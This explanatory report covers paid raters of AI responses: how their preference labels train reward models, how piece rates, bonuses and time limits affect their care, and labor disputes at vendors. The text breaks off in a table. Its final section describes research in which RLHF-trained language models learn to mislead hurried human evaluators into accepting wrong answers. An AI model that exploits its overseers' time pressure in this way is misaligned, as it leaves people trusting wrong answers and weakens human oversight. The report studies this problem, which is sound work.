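# Crowdworker incentives, time pressure and language model use by paid raters

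## What do paid raters do, and where do their ratings go?

Paid raters judge the responses of AI models for money. The companies behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use these judgments in training, most famously through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a language model to produce responses that people rate highly. Some raters are crowdworkers, who take small tasks on an online platform, usually without an employment contract. Others work for a vendor, a company that recruits, pays and checks raters on behalf of an AI developer. Researchers and developers often treat the ratings as input from many humans. Whether this is accurate depends on how carefully the raters work and how many of the ratings come from a language model instead of the rater.

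Project Lily, a current rating operation at OpenAI, uses hundreds of contractors. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media, describes the work from leaked instruction guides, Slack channels and real user prompts. Each contractor picks a task from a dashboard and sees a ChatGPT user's prompt or, in some cases, a whole conversation, sometimes with a summary of the user's past use of the chatbot. The contractor summarizes what the user appears to be asking, then rates and critiques a set of ChatGPT responses. One guide defines an excellent response as one that grasps the user's intent, helps accurately and has a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Other internal documents show contractors training ChatGPT to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as humanlike.

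A Lily task therefore produces both written text (the summary and the critique) and a judgment of how good the responses are. Most measurements of how often paid workers use language models concern written answers, so those figures do not apply to choices between two responses.

### From a rating to a trained model

Developers rarely publish how they collect and process such ratings. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025; latest edition September 2026) calls this one of the most opaque parts of the method. The standard procedure is well documented, though.

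Raters sometimes score each response from 1 to 5, and the developer can then pair the highest-scoring response with a lower one. More often, Lambert writes, raters compare two responses, A and B, directly on a scale from a strong preference for A to a strong preference for B. Training usually uses only a preference label, which records that one response to the prompt is better than another. Some early projects offered raters eight grades of preference but kept only which response they preferred, so a slight preference counted as much as a strong one.

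Developers train language models on raters' comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a designer to specify a numerical reward in advance. The alternative is to infer the goal from qualitative feedback, such as choices between pairs of behaviors, an approach that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces to work from 2011. People also find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one.

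From a large stock of labels the developer trains a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. The labels contain no numbers, so the developer needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses, and the prediction depends only on the gap between them. If r_A = 2 and r_B = 1, the gap is 1 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 0.73, so the reward model predicts that 73 raters in 100 would choose A. Equal scores give an even split, and a gap of 3 gives 95 in 100.

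Training reverses this calculation, starting from the raters' choices and searching for scores that make them probable. Each label for A widens the gap between the scores a little, each label for B narrows it, and surprising labels have a larger effect. When the gap is 1, a label for B has an effect of 0.73 and a label for A has an effect of 0.27, so the effects cancel when 73% of the labels favor A. If 90 of 100 raters had chosen A, the gap would settle at the natural logarithm of 90/10, about 2.2.

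Real datasets rarely hold a hundred labels for one pair of responses. The reward model instead pools labels across different prompts. Thousands of choices between, say, a blunt answer and a warm one all adjust the same parameters, and the result applies to responses that no rater has seen. A rater can also produce many labels with one ranking. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model of 2022 that preceded ChatGPT, raters ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, so one careless ranking can add dozens of unreliable labels to the data.

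The second of the two steps described in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) is reinforcement learning. The language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training algorithm shifts the language model toward answers with higher scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. No person needs to rate those answers. Some methods don't use a reward model. The best known, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses the same pairs to make the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. Label errors then reach the language model directly, rather than through a reward model's scores, but the method depends on the raters just as much.

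### Who the raters are

The best-known crowdwork platforms are Amazon Mechanical Turk, a general marketplace for small online tasks, and Prolific, which recruits people for research studies. Developers of commercial chatbots rely more on vendors, typically contracting with a data company to reach workers. Lambert describes the people who produce data for the most popular language models as professional workforces.

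Scale AI and Surge AI are two of the largest such companies. Thousands of their workers wrote and scored the answers that made ChatGPT fluent, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (roughly, "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026). Meta has used contractors from Scale AI's Outlier platform to review real conversations with its chatbot, according to Shibu's *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users’ Personal Data, Including Selfies* (2025). Google's suppliers of ratings have included Accenture and Appen, according to a Guardian report that Casilli reposted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* relays a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labeling firms.

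Hired experts are a newer group of raters. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), Mercor, a San Francisco company that began as a recruitment platform, places doctors, lawyers and engineers with AI labs to teach and grade models. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor has 30,000 contractors. Many of these experts have few better options. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, full-time employees with a second job in the evenings, and recent graduates with advanced degrees.

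The same worker may write text for one project and rate chatbots for the next. The 凤凰网 feature follows a former journalist, under the pseudonym Katya, who joined a Mercor project where several hundred people wrote sample questions, ideal answers and long lists of criteria for a good answer. Managers referred to the developer only as "the client". After that project ended abruptly, she moved to another Mercor project, where she assessed a chatbot's conversations with users for tone and how well it followed instructions.

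### Why the labels look like votes

Each rater chooses between responses, and the reward model's score reflects the combined choices of many raters. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes this statistically. For any prompt and pair of responses, some share of the population would prefer response A, and a label is the answer of one person drawn at random from that population. On this reading, a preference dataset works like an opinion poll, and more labels bring the reward model closer to what people in general prefer.

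The reading assumes that the raters resemble the population and that each label is the considered judgment of the person who submitted it. Liu and colleagues remark that mainstream reward models have rested on these assumptions, often without their builders noticing. OpenAI was more careful about the first assumption. Its InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), drew on about 40 screened contractors and described the result as alignment to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly its own labelers and researchers, rather than to human values in general. Raters also work from instructions, so a Lily contractor who marks down a flattering response may be expressing a personal preference or applying OpenAI's guide, and the label is the same in both cases.

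Liu and colleagues drop the second half of the assumption. In their model, a rater judges some items with care and answers the rest by flipping a coin. They call the share of careful items the commitment level, η (eta), which ranges from 0, where every label is random, to 1, where every label is a real judgment. Raters may flip coins because they are tired or lack expertise, without meaning harm, and Liu and colleagues expect people whom nobody monitors to save effort. Their model leaves out ratings that people copy from a language model and submit as their own. Copied ratings aren't random, so they can look like careful work.

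### How often raters agree

Two raters choosing at random between two responses would agree half the time. In the InstructGPT paper (2022), the raters who produced the training labels agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group whose ratings were not used for training agreed 77.3% of the time. Labelers agreed 72% of the time in an earlier OpenAI project on text summaries, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). The researchers on that project agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest, and about 95% of the time when they had discussed the comparisons. Some of the original disagreement probably arose because one person noticed something another had missed, although people who discuss a comparison can also reach agreement by deferring to each other.

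An agreement rate alone does not show why raters disagree. A rate of 72.6%, for example, could arise if every rater judged carefully and each comparison split them 84 to 16, since 0.84² + 0.16² is about 0.73. It could also arise if all raters had identical tastes but answered only 67% of items carefully and guessed on the rest. Two raters would then both be careful on 0.67², or 45%, of the items and always agree there, and they would agree by chance on half of the remainder. The minority labels carry information about what people want in the first case but are errors in the second.

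Recent figures for rater agreement come mainly from small research evaluations, not from the data that developers train on. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a paper on generating arguments, reports one of the lowest. Its human raters agreed on which of two arguments was more persuasive 56% of the time, barely above chance, although all of them had passed two attention checks. For *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three raters compared 400 pairs of responses in conversations about dementia care, with ties allowed. Their agreement was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. InstructGPT's 72.6% would be about 0.45 on a comparable scale if raters chose each side equally often. Agreement rises when the question has a clearer answer. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), pairs of raters agreed 88.9% of the time, but they were deciding whether a response broke a stated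 rule, not which of two responses they preferred.

There is no evidence in these numbers that raters have become much better or worse since 2022. Their performance seems to depend more on the question they are asked than on the year. These results are hard to compare directly with a leading developer's current labels because the data are private. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with its full human preference data and the methods behind them.

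### How much human rating remains in 2026

Human raters are no longer the default source of most kinds of training data. Language models now write most of the example answers that developers once bought from people, and developers also use AI feedback, which is ratings they openly obtain from a model. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a model's costs less than a cent. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, for example, a model applies a principle that people wrote beforehand to pick the better of two responses.

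Some paid rating work has accordingly shifted from choosing between responses to writing the standard for judging them. Katya's lists of criteria are an example, and a model can apply each list to any number of answers. 虎嗅's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese business report on the data industry, describes a similar shift in demand, from labels toward complete tasks, simulated working environments and automatic checkers. Most of this work is written or technical, so findings about copied text apply to it more directly than to preference labels.

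People still rate responses directly, and Lily is one example. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that Anthropic uses human review for users who switch the setting on, and that Google tells Gemini users that people review some saved chats. People outside the companies don't know the exact balance between human and AI preference labels in the newest models. Lambert thinks leading labs still regard human preference data as a competitive advantage, even though AI feedback often does about as well in academic experiments.

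Human labels also lose much of their value from one model to the next, because they work best when they compare responses from the model in training or a closely related one. A developer that wants human judgment in its next model therefore has to buy new labels, on the training run's schedule. Lambert describes a typical smaller contract as worth about $500,000 and lasting six weeks. The vendor delivers a batch every week, the developer expects to discard more of the early batches, and the team hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth.

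## How are raters paid, and does the form of pay change the care they take?

Developers buy preference labels by the batch, but raters are paid by the task, by the hour or by a mixture of the two. *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* (2024) divides crudwork payment into flat rates per task, pay adjusted for time, and pay adjusted for quality. The form of pay determines what a rater gains or loses by reading a response more carefully.

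### What each form of pay rewards

The standard arrangement on Amazon Mechanical Turk is a piece rate, a flat payment for each task, so raters earn more per hour by working faster. At $1 a task, a rater who spends four minutes per task earns $15 an hour, and one who spends two minutes earns $30. The faster rater may be a better reader or may have skimmed both responses, but the pay is the same either way unless someone checks the work.

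Hourly pay removes the reward for speed, but it doesn't reward care either, because a distracted rater earns as much as an attentive one. Some vendors therefore cap the paid time for each task. In AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 report on American data workers, a worker at the vendor Telus says workers were allowed five minutes to review a video and were paid for only five if they took ten. A former worker on Scale AI's Outlier platform describes a harsher rule, under which a task expired if it ran past its limit and the worker received nothing for it.

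Other employers top up the pay of slow workers. For the 2022 paper *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, researchers paid Mechanical Turk workers a piece rate to judge machine-written text. A script estimated each worker's hourly earnings, and the researchers added a bonus when these fell below $15.

The table shows what a rater would earn per hour under each scheme, assuming that another task is always available.

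| Form of pay | 2 minutes a task | 4 minutes a task | 8 minutes a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 a task | $30 | $15 | $7.50 |
| $1 a task, topped up to $15 an hour | $30 | $15 | $15 |
| $15 an hour | $15 | $15 | $15 |
| $15 an hour, for at most 4 minutes a task | $15 | $15 | $7.50 |
| $15 an hour, nothing for tasks over 4 minutes | $15 | $15 | $0 |

A rater whose pay is capped at four minutes per comparison gains nothing by rushing an easy one but loses money on a hard one that takes longer. The cap therefore discourages care on hard comparisons, which need it most.

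Any of these schemes can include a bonus for quality. The bonus requires a check on the work, such as golden questions, which are items with a known or near-certain answer mixed in with the rest. It encourages care only as far as care improves the rater's chance of passing the check.

Researchers collecting preference labels have used plain piece rates. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a project on simulating human feedback, paid crowdworkers $0.25 for each pair of responses they compared. The researchers expected each comparison to take at most a minute and aimed for average pay of $15 an hour. At $0.25 a label, labeling each of their roughly 20,000 pairs once would cost about $5,000. A worker who decided in 30 seconds would earn $30 an hour, and one who took two minutes would earn $7.50. For the entry test, the project paid $6 for 24 trial comparisons and $0.50 for two minutes spent reading the guidelines.

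### What raters earn, and how much of their time is unpaid

Many vendors don't pay for such tests, according to the survey behind *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (Alphabet Workers Union, 2025). The union, which is part of the Communications Workers of America, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. They tried out the questions on union members, then distributed the survey through social media and worker networks. The respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize. Some were writers or safety evaluators, not raters of model responses.

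Their median wage was $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Part-time employees earned $14.60, while full-time employees and independent contractors both earned about $21. These rates leave out a good deal of working time:

- 66% spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% received pay for time without tasks.
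- 53% received no pay for the tests that qualify them for a job.
- 26% received no pay for training. Among independent contractors the figure was 56%.

A rater who earned the median wage, worked the median hours and also waited eight unpaid hours a week would make $11.76 for each hour at the computer. Only 22 respondents had ever worked out their hourly pay with waiting time included, and 73% of those believed it had fallen below the minimum wage at some point.

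The respondents chose to take part, and workers with complaints had more reason to do so. The union also has an interest in the results. One goal listed in the introduction to the questionnaire, TechEquity and AWU-CWA's *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, is to "support the efforts of worker organizations working to build worker power". The figures are good evidence that unpaid waiting and testing exist at large vendors, but weaker evidence of how common they are.

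Pay elsewhere varies enormously. Bianet reported in October 2026 that credentialed experts on platforms such as Mercor, Surge and Outlier can earn $150 an hour or more, though the work is insecure. Stanford Social Innovation Review cites a 2023 Time report that Sama, an OpenAI contractor, paid workers in Kenya take-home wages as low as $1.32 an hour. Those workers were reviewing toxic text for a safety filter, not comparing responses. Unpaid time is common outside the United States too. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* cites a 2022 study in which platform workers in the Global South averaged 22.7 hours a week on their platform, 7.8 of them unpaid.

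### The multitask argument

Economists have a standard reason to expect piece rates to reduce care. If an employer can count the comparisons a rater completes but cannot see how closely the rater reads, paying per comparison rewards speed but not close reading. Reading closely takes time and attention that the rater could spend on more comparisons, so a rater who wants to earn more will read less closely. *Motivation and incentives in an online labor market* (Fest, Kvaløy and colleagues, 2019) traces this multitask argument to a 1991 paper by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom and a 1992 paper by George Baker.

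On this argument, a higher piece rate makes the problem worse. At AlpacaFarm's $0.25 a pair, a rater who cuts the time per comparison from 60 seconds to 30 earns an extra $15 an hour, and at $0.50 a pair the extra is $30. Raising an hourly wage doesn't increase the reward for rushing in this way.

The argument holds only if the employer cannot see quality or ignores it. Safelite, an American company that installs car windshields, became 44% more productive after it switched from hourly wages to piece rates. Mao, Kamar and colleagues (2013), in *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, point out that Safelite also had a policy that discouraged careless installation. The argument also assumes that workers care only about money and effort, but some may work carefully out of pride.

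### Paying by the task or by the minute

Mao and colleagues tested different forms of pay by having 356 Mechanical Turk workers look for planets. Each task showed a graph of a star's brightness over about 35 days, recorded by the Kepler space telescope. A planet passing in front of the star causes a small dip, and workers drew a box around any dip they noticed. The researchers had added artificial dips to some of the graphs, so they knew the right answers.

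In one experiment, workers were randomly assigned to be paid per graph, per box or per minute. The rates were set after a pilot so that all three would pay about $4.80 an hour. Nobody's pay depended on accuracy.

| Form of pay | Earnings per hour | Seconds per graph | Boxes per graph | Boxes that were correct | Dips found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.31 cents a graph | $5.58 | 21 | 1.38 | 66.0% | 45.4% |
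| 1.97 cents a box | $4.80 | 28 | 1.90 | 63.5% | 48.5% |
| 8 cents a minute | $4.80 | 35 | 1.35 | 71.3% | 49.7% |

Workers did more of whatever earned them money. Those paid per graph finished fastest and missed the most dips. Those paid per box drew 40% more boxes than those paid by the minute, and more of their boxes were wrong. Workers paid by the minute were the most accurate and spent over 60% longer on each graph than those paid per graph. But they were also inactive for 15% of the time, compared with 10% in the other groups.

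The extra time improved accuracy only modestly. The share of correct boxes rose by about five percentage points and the share of dips found by about four. But the researchers required raters to spend at least five seconds on each graph, which limited how much they could rush. A piece rate without that minimum might reduce accuracy more.

Fest and colleagues found no harm from piece rates. They gave 2,700 Mechanical Turk workers ten minutes to transcribe fragments of an old Latin text, shown as pictures to prevent copying and pasting. They paid everyone $2 and randomly assigned workers to earn an extra 0, 1 or 5 cents per fragment. Workers without a piece rate submitted 22.2 fragments on average. Each piece rate raised output by about 1.4 fragments, or 6%, and the error score stayed at about 1.8% in every group.

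Fest and colleagues tested whether workers kept up their quality because they feared that the researchers would reject bad work. They told 400 more workers that nobody would check for typing errors and that approval was automatic. These workers did not become less accurate either. Fest and colleagues suggest that online workers take some pride in doing a decent job.

Pride may be part of the explanation, but workers also had little to gain by rushing. Because of the fixed $2, a worker on the 5-cent rate who doubled their output would have earned only 36% more. Under AlpacaFarm's piece rate, doubling the speed doubles the pay. Transcribers also have little they can skip, because they must type every fragment to submit it. Someone looking for planets can glance at a graph and move on, and someone comparing two responses can click on one without reading either.

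Fest and colleagues also report that workers who submitted more fragments made slightly fewer errors. Skilled typists are both faster and more accurate, so this pattern could appear even if each worker made more mistakes when rushing. The comparison between randomly assigned piece rates is better evidence of whether hurrying causes errors.

### Paying more, and paying for quality

Early experiments suggested that higher pay leads workers to do more work but not to do it better. In 2009 Winter Mason and Duncan Watts offered Mechanical Turk workers different fixed rates per task and let them stop whenever they liked. *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* (Yin, Chen and Sun, 2013) reports that better-paid workers completed more tasks, but the quality of their work was no higher. Workers on higher rates also named a higher sum as fair pay for the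 task, so they may not have felt any better rewarded. Mason and Watts also compared a piece rate with a quota, which paid only after a worker had finished a bundle of tasks. Workers put in more effort under the quota, according to Mao and colleagues.

*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Slivkins and colleagues, 2015) showed that pay can improve quality under some conditions. In the main experiment, 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers each proofread an article to which the researchers had added 20 spelling errors. All received $0.50. One group could earn another $1 by finding 75% of the errors that other workers found, another received the extra $1 unconditionally, and a third received no bonus.

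Workers with the conditional bonus found 1.3 more errors on average than workers without a bonus. The unconditional bonus produced the same gain but cost $1.50 a worker instead of $0.97. Ho and colleagues also told half of the workers in each group that finding a single error would guarantee the basic payment. In the group without a bonus, this guarantee led workers to find 1.5 fewer errors.

The effect of the guarantee suggests that Mechanical Turk workers normally expect someone to check their work. An employer on the platform can reject a task, which costs the worker the payment and lowers the approval rating that gives access to other jobs. Ho and colleagues express this in a formula for what a worker expects to gain from work of quality q:

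U(q) = p × Pr(base | q) + b × Pr(bonus | q) − c(q)

Here p is the basic payment, b is the bonus, and c(q) is the cost of the effort. The two probabilities are the worker's own estimates of the chance of receiving each payment. Suppose careful work costs a worker the equivalent of 20 cents in extra effort. A $1 bonus makes that effort worthwhile if care raises the chance of earning it by more than 20 percentage points. A 5-cent bonus can never make it worthwhile on its own. In another proofreading experiment, a 5-cent bonus had no detectable benefit, while each additional dollar of bonus was associated with 1.4 more errors found.

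The formula also explains how an unconditional raise can help. A worker who fears rejection has more to lose when the task pays $1.50 than when it pays $0.50. Ho and colleagues think earlier experiments did not show this effect because their tasks were easy, or because the instructions already showed workers what would be acceptable.

A bonus also helps only if more effort can improve the answer. Ho and colleagues found that a bonus improved results when workers judged whether two pictures were identical, but had no clear effect when they copied out handwriting or transcribed heavily accented speech. Workers without a bonus already got 95.2% of the handwritten words right, so there was little room to improve. They got only 75.4% of the spoken words right, but those who spent longer did no better, which suggests they had reached the limit of their ability. In the proofreading and picture tasks,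 workers who took more time got better results.

The exact size of a bonus matters less once it is large enough to notice. Yin and colleagues offered bonuses of 4, 8, 16 or 32 cents on top of a basic payment of 1 cent, and workers did about equally well at every level. Every group was offered a bonus, so the experiment could not show whether bonuses help at all. Workers did respond to changes in pay. The task was to find five differences between two pictures, and workers whose bonus fell from 32 cents to 4 for a second pair did worse than workers offered 4 cents both times. The change in the number of differences they found, from the first pair to the second, was 0.62 lower than in the other group. If raters react in the same way, a vendor that cuts the rate partway through a project may get less careful work than one that paid the lower rate from the start.

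### Clear rules compared with a bonus

Instructions can matter more than money. Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, asked 307 people on Prolific whether 100 photographed building entrances were accessible to wheelchair users. One group received detailed rules, another incomplete rules, and a third only a general standard, that a wheelchair user must be able to enter without help. Half of the participants could earn a £3 bonus on top of their £4.50 pay if eight of ten randomly chosen answers were correct.

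This was a substantial incentive. Going from being right 75% of the time to 85% raises a person's chance of getting at least eight out of ten from 53% to 82%, which is worth £0.88 on average. Someone guessing at random would score that high about 5% of the time.

Participants with the bonus worked 27% more slowly but were only slightly more accurate (80.1% compared with 78.2%). The bonus made a significant difference only among those with detailed rules. The rules had a much larger effect, with accuracy at 85.6% for detailed rules, 76.8% for incomplete rules and 74.9% for the general standard.

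Part of this advantage comes from how Laux and colleagues defined a correct answer. One of the researchers labeled the photographs using the detailed rules, which require, for example, that a ramp have a handrail. A participant with only the general standard could reasonably accept a ramp without one and be marked wrong. The incomplete rules also left out the handrail, which may be why they helped so little. The experiment therefore shows that detailed rules bring answers closer to the employer's definition, but not that they make people more careful.

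*Better pay, clearer guidance*, a later commentary by Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2025), argues that AI developers have an economic incentive to improve both pay and instructions. Their experiment supports improving instructions more strongly than raising pay. For preference labels, though, detailed rules can replace the rater's own preference with the developer's.

### Which findings apply to preference labels?

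None of these experiments varied the pay for choosing between two model responses, so whether their findings apply to that task depends on how closely it resembles the tasks they tested.

More effort probably improves many preference labels. A rater who reads closely may notice a false statement or an ignored instruction. Close reading helps less when the choice is between two good answers in different styles.

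Ho and colleagues could count the spelling errors a worker found, but a single preference label gives almost no evidence of how carefully the rater made it. If care doesn't affect a rater's chance of being paid, the first two terms of Ho and colleagues' formula stay the same however carefully the rater works, so higher pay gives no financial reason to take more care.

Raters expect some kind of check. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, 31% of respondents said they had been suspended at some point, mostly without pay, and only 14% found the standards for remaining in good standing completely clear. Some uncertainty can be useful to an employer. Ho and colleagues found that proofreaders looked harder when the bonus required 25% of the errors others had found than when it required five errors, although the two targets were roughly the same. But those proofreaders knew what a spelling error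 was, and a rater who doesn't know what the vendor counts as a good judgment can't direct extra effort in the same way.

Among the experiments on forms of pay, the planet search is probably the closest match to rating work. The task was ambiguous, nobody's pay depended on accuracy, and a worker could move on after a glance. If raters responded the same way, a piece rate would make them considerably faster and somewhat less accurate than hourly pay. Transcription is a poorer match because workers cannot skip the main part of the work.

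Workers do not take every opportunity to earn more, though. *Making Better Use of the Crowd*, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan's survey of crowdwork research, describes an experiment in which 175 Mechanical Turk workers rolled a die in private and earned $0.25 for each point they reported. Honest reports would average about 3.5, and the highest possible average was 6. The actual average was 3.91, so the workers as a group took about a sixth of the extra money they could have made by lying. Vaughan also describes an experiment in which workers labeled medical images. Those who were told that their labels would be thrown away did worse work than those who were told nothing about the purpose, although they labeled about as many images.

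The experiments on piece rates and bonuses from 2009 to 2019 predate ChatGPT. At the time, a worker who wanted to save effort had to skim, guess or stop early. A piece rate now also rewards a rater who submits a language model's choice as their own, if copying is faster than reading.

In *Complex tasks and motivating crowdworkers*, Adena and Harke (2021) planned a more direct test of how pay affects subjective ratings. About 4,500 people would rate newspaper articles, partly for the emotions they aroused, and would gain or lose up to £0.75 depending on three simple attention checks. Adena and Harke predicted that people threatened with a deduction would make fewer mistakes on questions with verifiable answers and put less effort into the rest. This applies the multitask argument to ratings, but they wrote the plan before collecting any data, so it provides no evidence that they were right.

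One alternative is to pay raters for predicting each other's answers. *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, a 2011 experiment on Mechanical Turk, compared 14 financial and social incentives. Workers were most accurate when their pay depended on predicting what other workers would answer. Using this incentive for preference labels carries a risk, because a rater with an unusual but sincere preference would earn more by hiding it.

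In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) recruited raters on Prolific and tied a bonus to golden questions drawn from preference data. This study comes closest to a pay experiment on preference labels. Its main experimental finding was that the golden questions revealed how raters were behaving better than ordinary attention checks did. It does not show how much care the bonus added. To measure that, researchers would have to randomly assign raters to different forms of pay for the same pairs of responses. They could then repeat some pairs later and see which group answered more consistently.

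## How much time do raters get, and what do time limits do to their ratings?

Google's raters at GlobalLogic, a Hitachi-owned vendor, work under time limits. One rater told the Guardian in September 2025 that her limit for reading, fact-checking and rating about 500 words had fallen from 30 minutes to 15. Reading 500 words takes two minutes at an ordinary speed of 250 words a minute, so the change cut her time for fact-checking and rating from 28 minutes to 13. If each fact takes two minutes to check, she could check at most 14 facts before the change and six afterwards.

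GlobalLogic employed about 1,400 raters for Google in May 2025, down from 1,800 in January, according to Fraizer's *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (2025). Generalists start at $16 an hour. "Super raters", who usually have a master's degree or a doctorate, earn $20 or more for the same kind of work. People hired through staffing agencies earn about two-thirds as much as their coworkers. Raters grade chatbot answers and also rewrite them.

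The company laid off hundreds of workers in early 2025, and managers told at least one of the remaining teams to expect more work. According to a WIRED report that Goreja (2025) summarizes, Google's vendors laid off over 200 more people that August, and GlobalLogic was the most affected.

GlobalLogic also fired raters who were organizing a union. Ricardo Levario, who led a team of super raters, circulated a survey about pay and working conditions. Fortune (2025) reported that the company then introduced a policy on its "social spaces" that barred raters from using its chat channels during working hours. It fired Levario in February 2025, hours after answering a complaint he had sent to Hitachi, and later fired a second organizer, Michael Bailey. Both men filed complaints with the federal National Labor Relations Board.

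Restricting conversation between raters could also affect their ratings. The researchers on OpenAI's 2020 summarization project agreed with each other far more often after discussing their comparisons. Raters who can't talk to each other have to notice everything themselves within the time limit.

### Three-minute deadlines at Appen

In 2023, raters at another Google vendor, Appen, had even less time to check answers from Bard, the chatbot Google later renamed Gemini. *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023) describes internal documents with deadlines as short as three minutes for auditing an answer. NPR reported that Appen's raters earned $14 to $14.50 an hour at the time and could work at most 29 hours a week.

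Ed Stackhouse, an Appen employee who had rated for Google for ten years, wrote to Congress in May 2023 that the pace of the work could make Bard a "faulty" and "dangerous" product. In *Statement from Ed Stackhouse, Google rater, AI worker* (2023), he describes getting two or three minutes for tasks that take ten minutes to verify. He said an automated system locked the accounts of raters who took too long, which could keep them from paid work for days or weeks. Raters could hand back a task that allowed too little time, but handing back too many could also lead to a lockout. Google disputed that an AI flagged raters for exceeding time targets and said that Appen handled all performance reviews.

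In June 2023 Appen dismissed six raters, citing business conditions. The raters filed a complaint alleging that they were dismissed for their organizing and Stackhouse's letter, and Appen reinstated them before the end of the month. The complaint named Google as a joint employer, according to the Alphabet Workers Union. That September, American lawmakers wrote about the treatment of data workers to nine companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Scale AI (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, *Rep. Jayapal, Sen. Markey Lead Colleagues in Demanding Answers from AI Companies*, 2023). The lawmakers warned that people expected to screen out dangerous chatbot answers may have little time to assess them (Office of Sen. Edward Markey, 2023).

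These accounts come from workers in a labor dispute, and there is no public data on how typical their deadlines were. Short limits are not unusual, though. AlpacaFarm expected each comparison to take a minute at most, and the Telus worker in the union survey had five minutes for each video.

### Does it matter if Google's ratings are hurried?

Google told Alba that the ratings "don't directly impact the output of our models" and that it had other ways to improve accuracy. It also said that raters scored answers on a sliding scale to give it more precise feedback for improving the models. Both statements can be true, because in RLHF the ratings affect the language model only through a reward model. A company can also use ratings to decide which version of a model to release. Google's reply therefore doesn't show how much a hurried rating affects the answers users see. When Fraizer asked about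 GlobalLogic in 2025, Google said that Hitachi employs these raters and is responsible for their working conditions.

Google also said that some raters who worried about accuracy may have been training the model for tone or presentation instead. Its guidelines, which Alba obtained, support part of this. Raters were told to look for misleading content using their own knowledge or a "quick web search", and did not need to perform "a rigorous fact check" when rating helpfulness. One sample answer gave the wrong release year for a Michael Jackson film, which counted as a minor error. But another example concerned evidence for the right dose of a blood pressure drug.

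Three minutes may be enough to follow such instructions. The rating then shows whether an answer looks accurate after a brief search, and a developer who treats it as a measure of accuracy will overestimate how much the rater checked.

### Random slips and shared shortcuts

Haste can cause both random and systematic errors. A hurried rater may misread a sentence or click on the wrong response. These slips favor neither response, so they partly cancel out when a developer collects many labels. A rater without time to check the facts may also rely on what is visible at a glance, such as an answer's length, fluency or confident tone. Many raters use the same cues, so their errors favor the same kinds of answer.

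Suppose raters compare an accurate but hesitant answer with a confident one that contains a hidden error. Given enough time, 80% of raters would find the error and prefer the accurate answer. Now suppose half of the raters are too rushed to look for it. If the rushed raters guess at random, the accurate answer still wins with 65% of the labels. If they all choose the confident answer, the accurate one loses with 40%, and collecting more labels would make the developer more certain of the wrong result.

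The reward model can learn the shortcut too. It is trained to predict raters' choices, so if confident wording predicts them well, it will score confident wording higher. Training then rewards the language model for sounding confident, whether or not it is right.

### Judging answers in three to ten minutes

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people with little time could judge answers a model gave before and after RLHF. They hired 35 people through Upwork, a freelancing site, to judge answers to questions about long passages, and ten engineering and computer science students to judge computer programs.

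Each person on the reading task saw a passage, a question, two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,800 words, so someone reading 250 words a minute would get through only a fifth of an average passage in that time. The official answers came from people who had read the passages without a time limit. The students had ten minutes for each program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct decisions. On the reading task, a correct decision paid $3 and a wrong one $1.50.

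RLHF barely improved the models' accuracy, but evaluators accepted their answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often and became worse at spotting wrong ones. The table gives results for three versions of the training, each with a different source of reward.

| Task | Source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted, before and after RLHF | Judgments that were wrong, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
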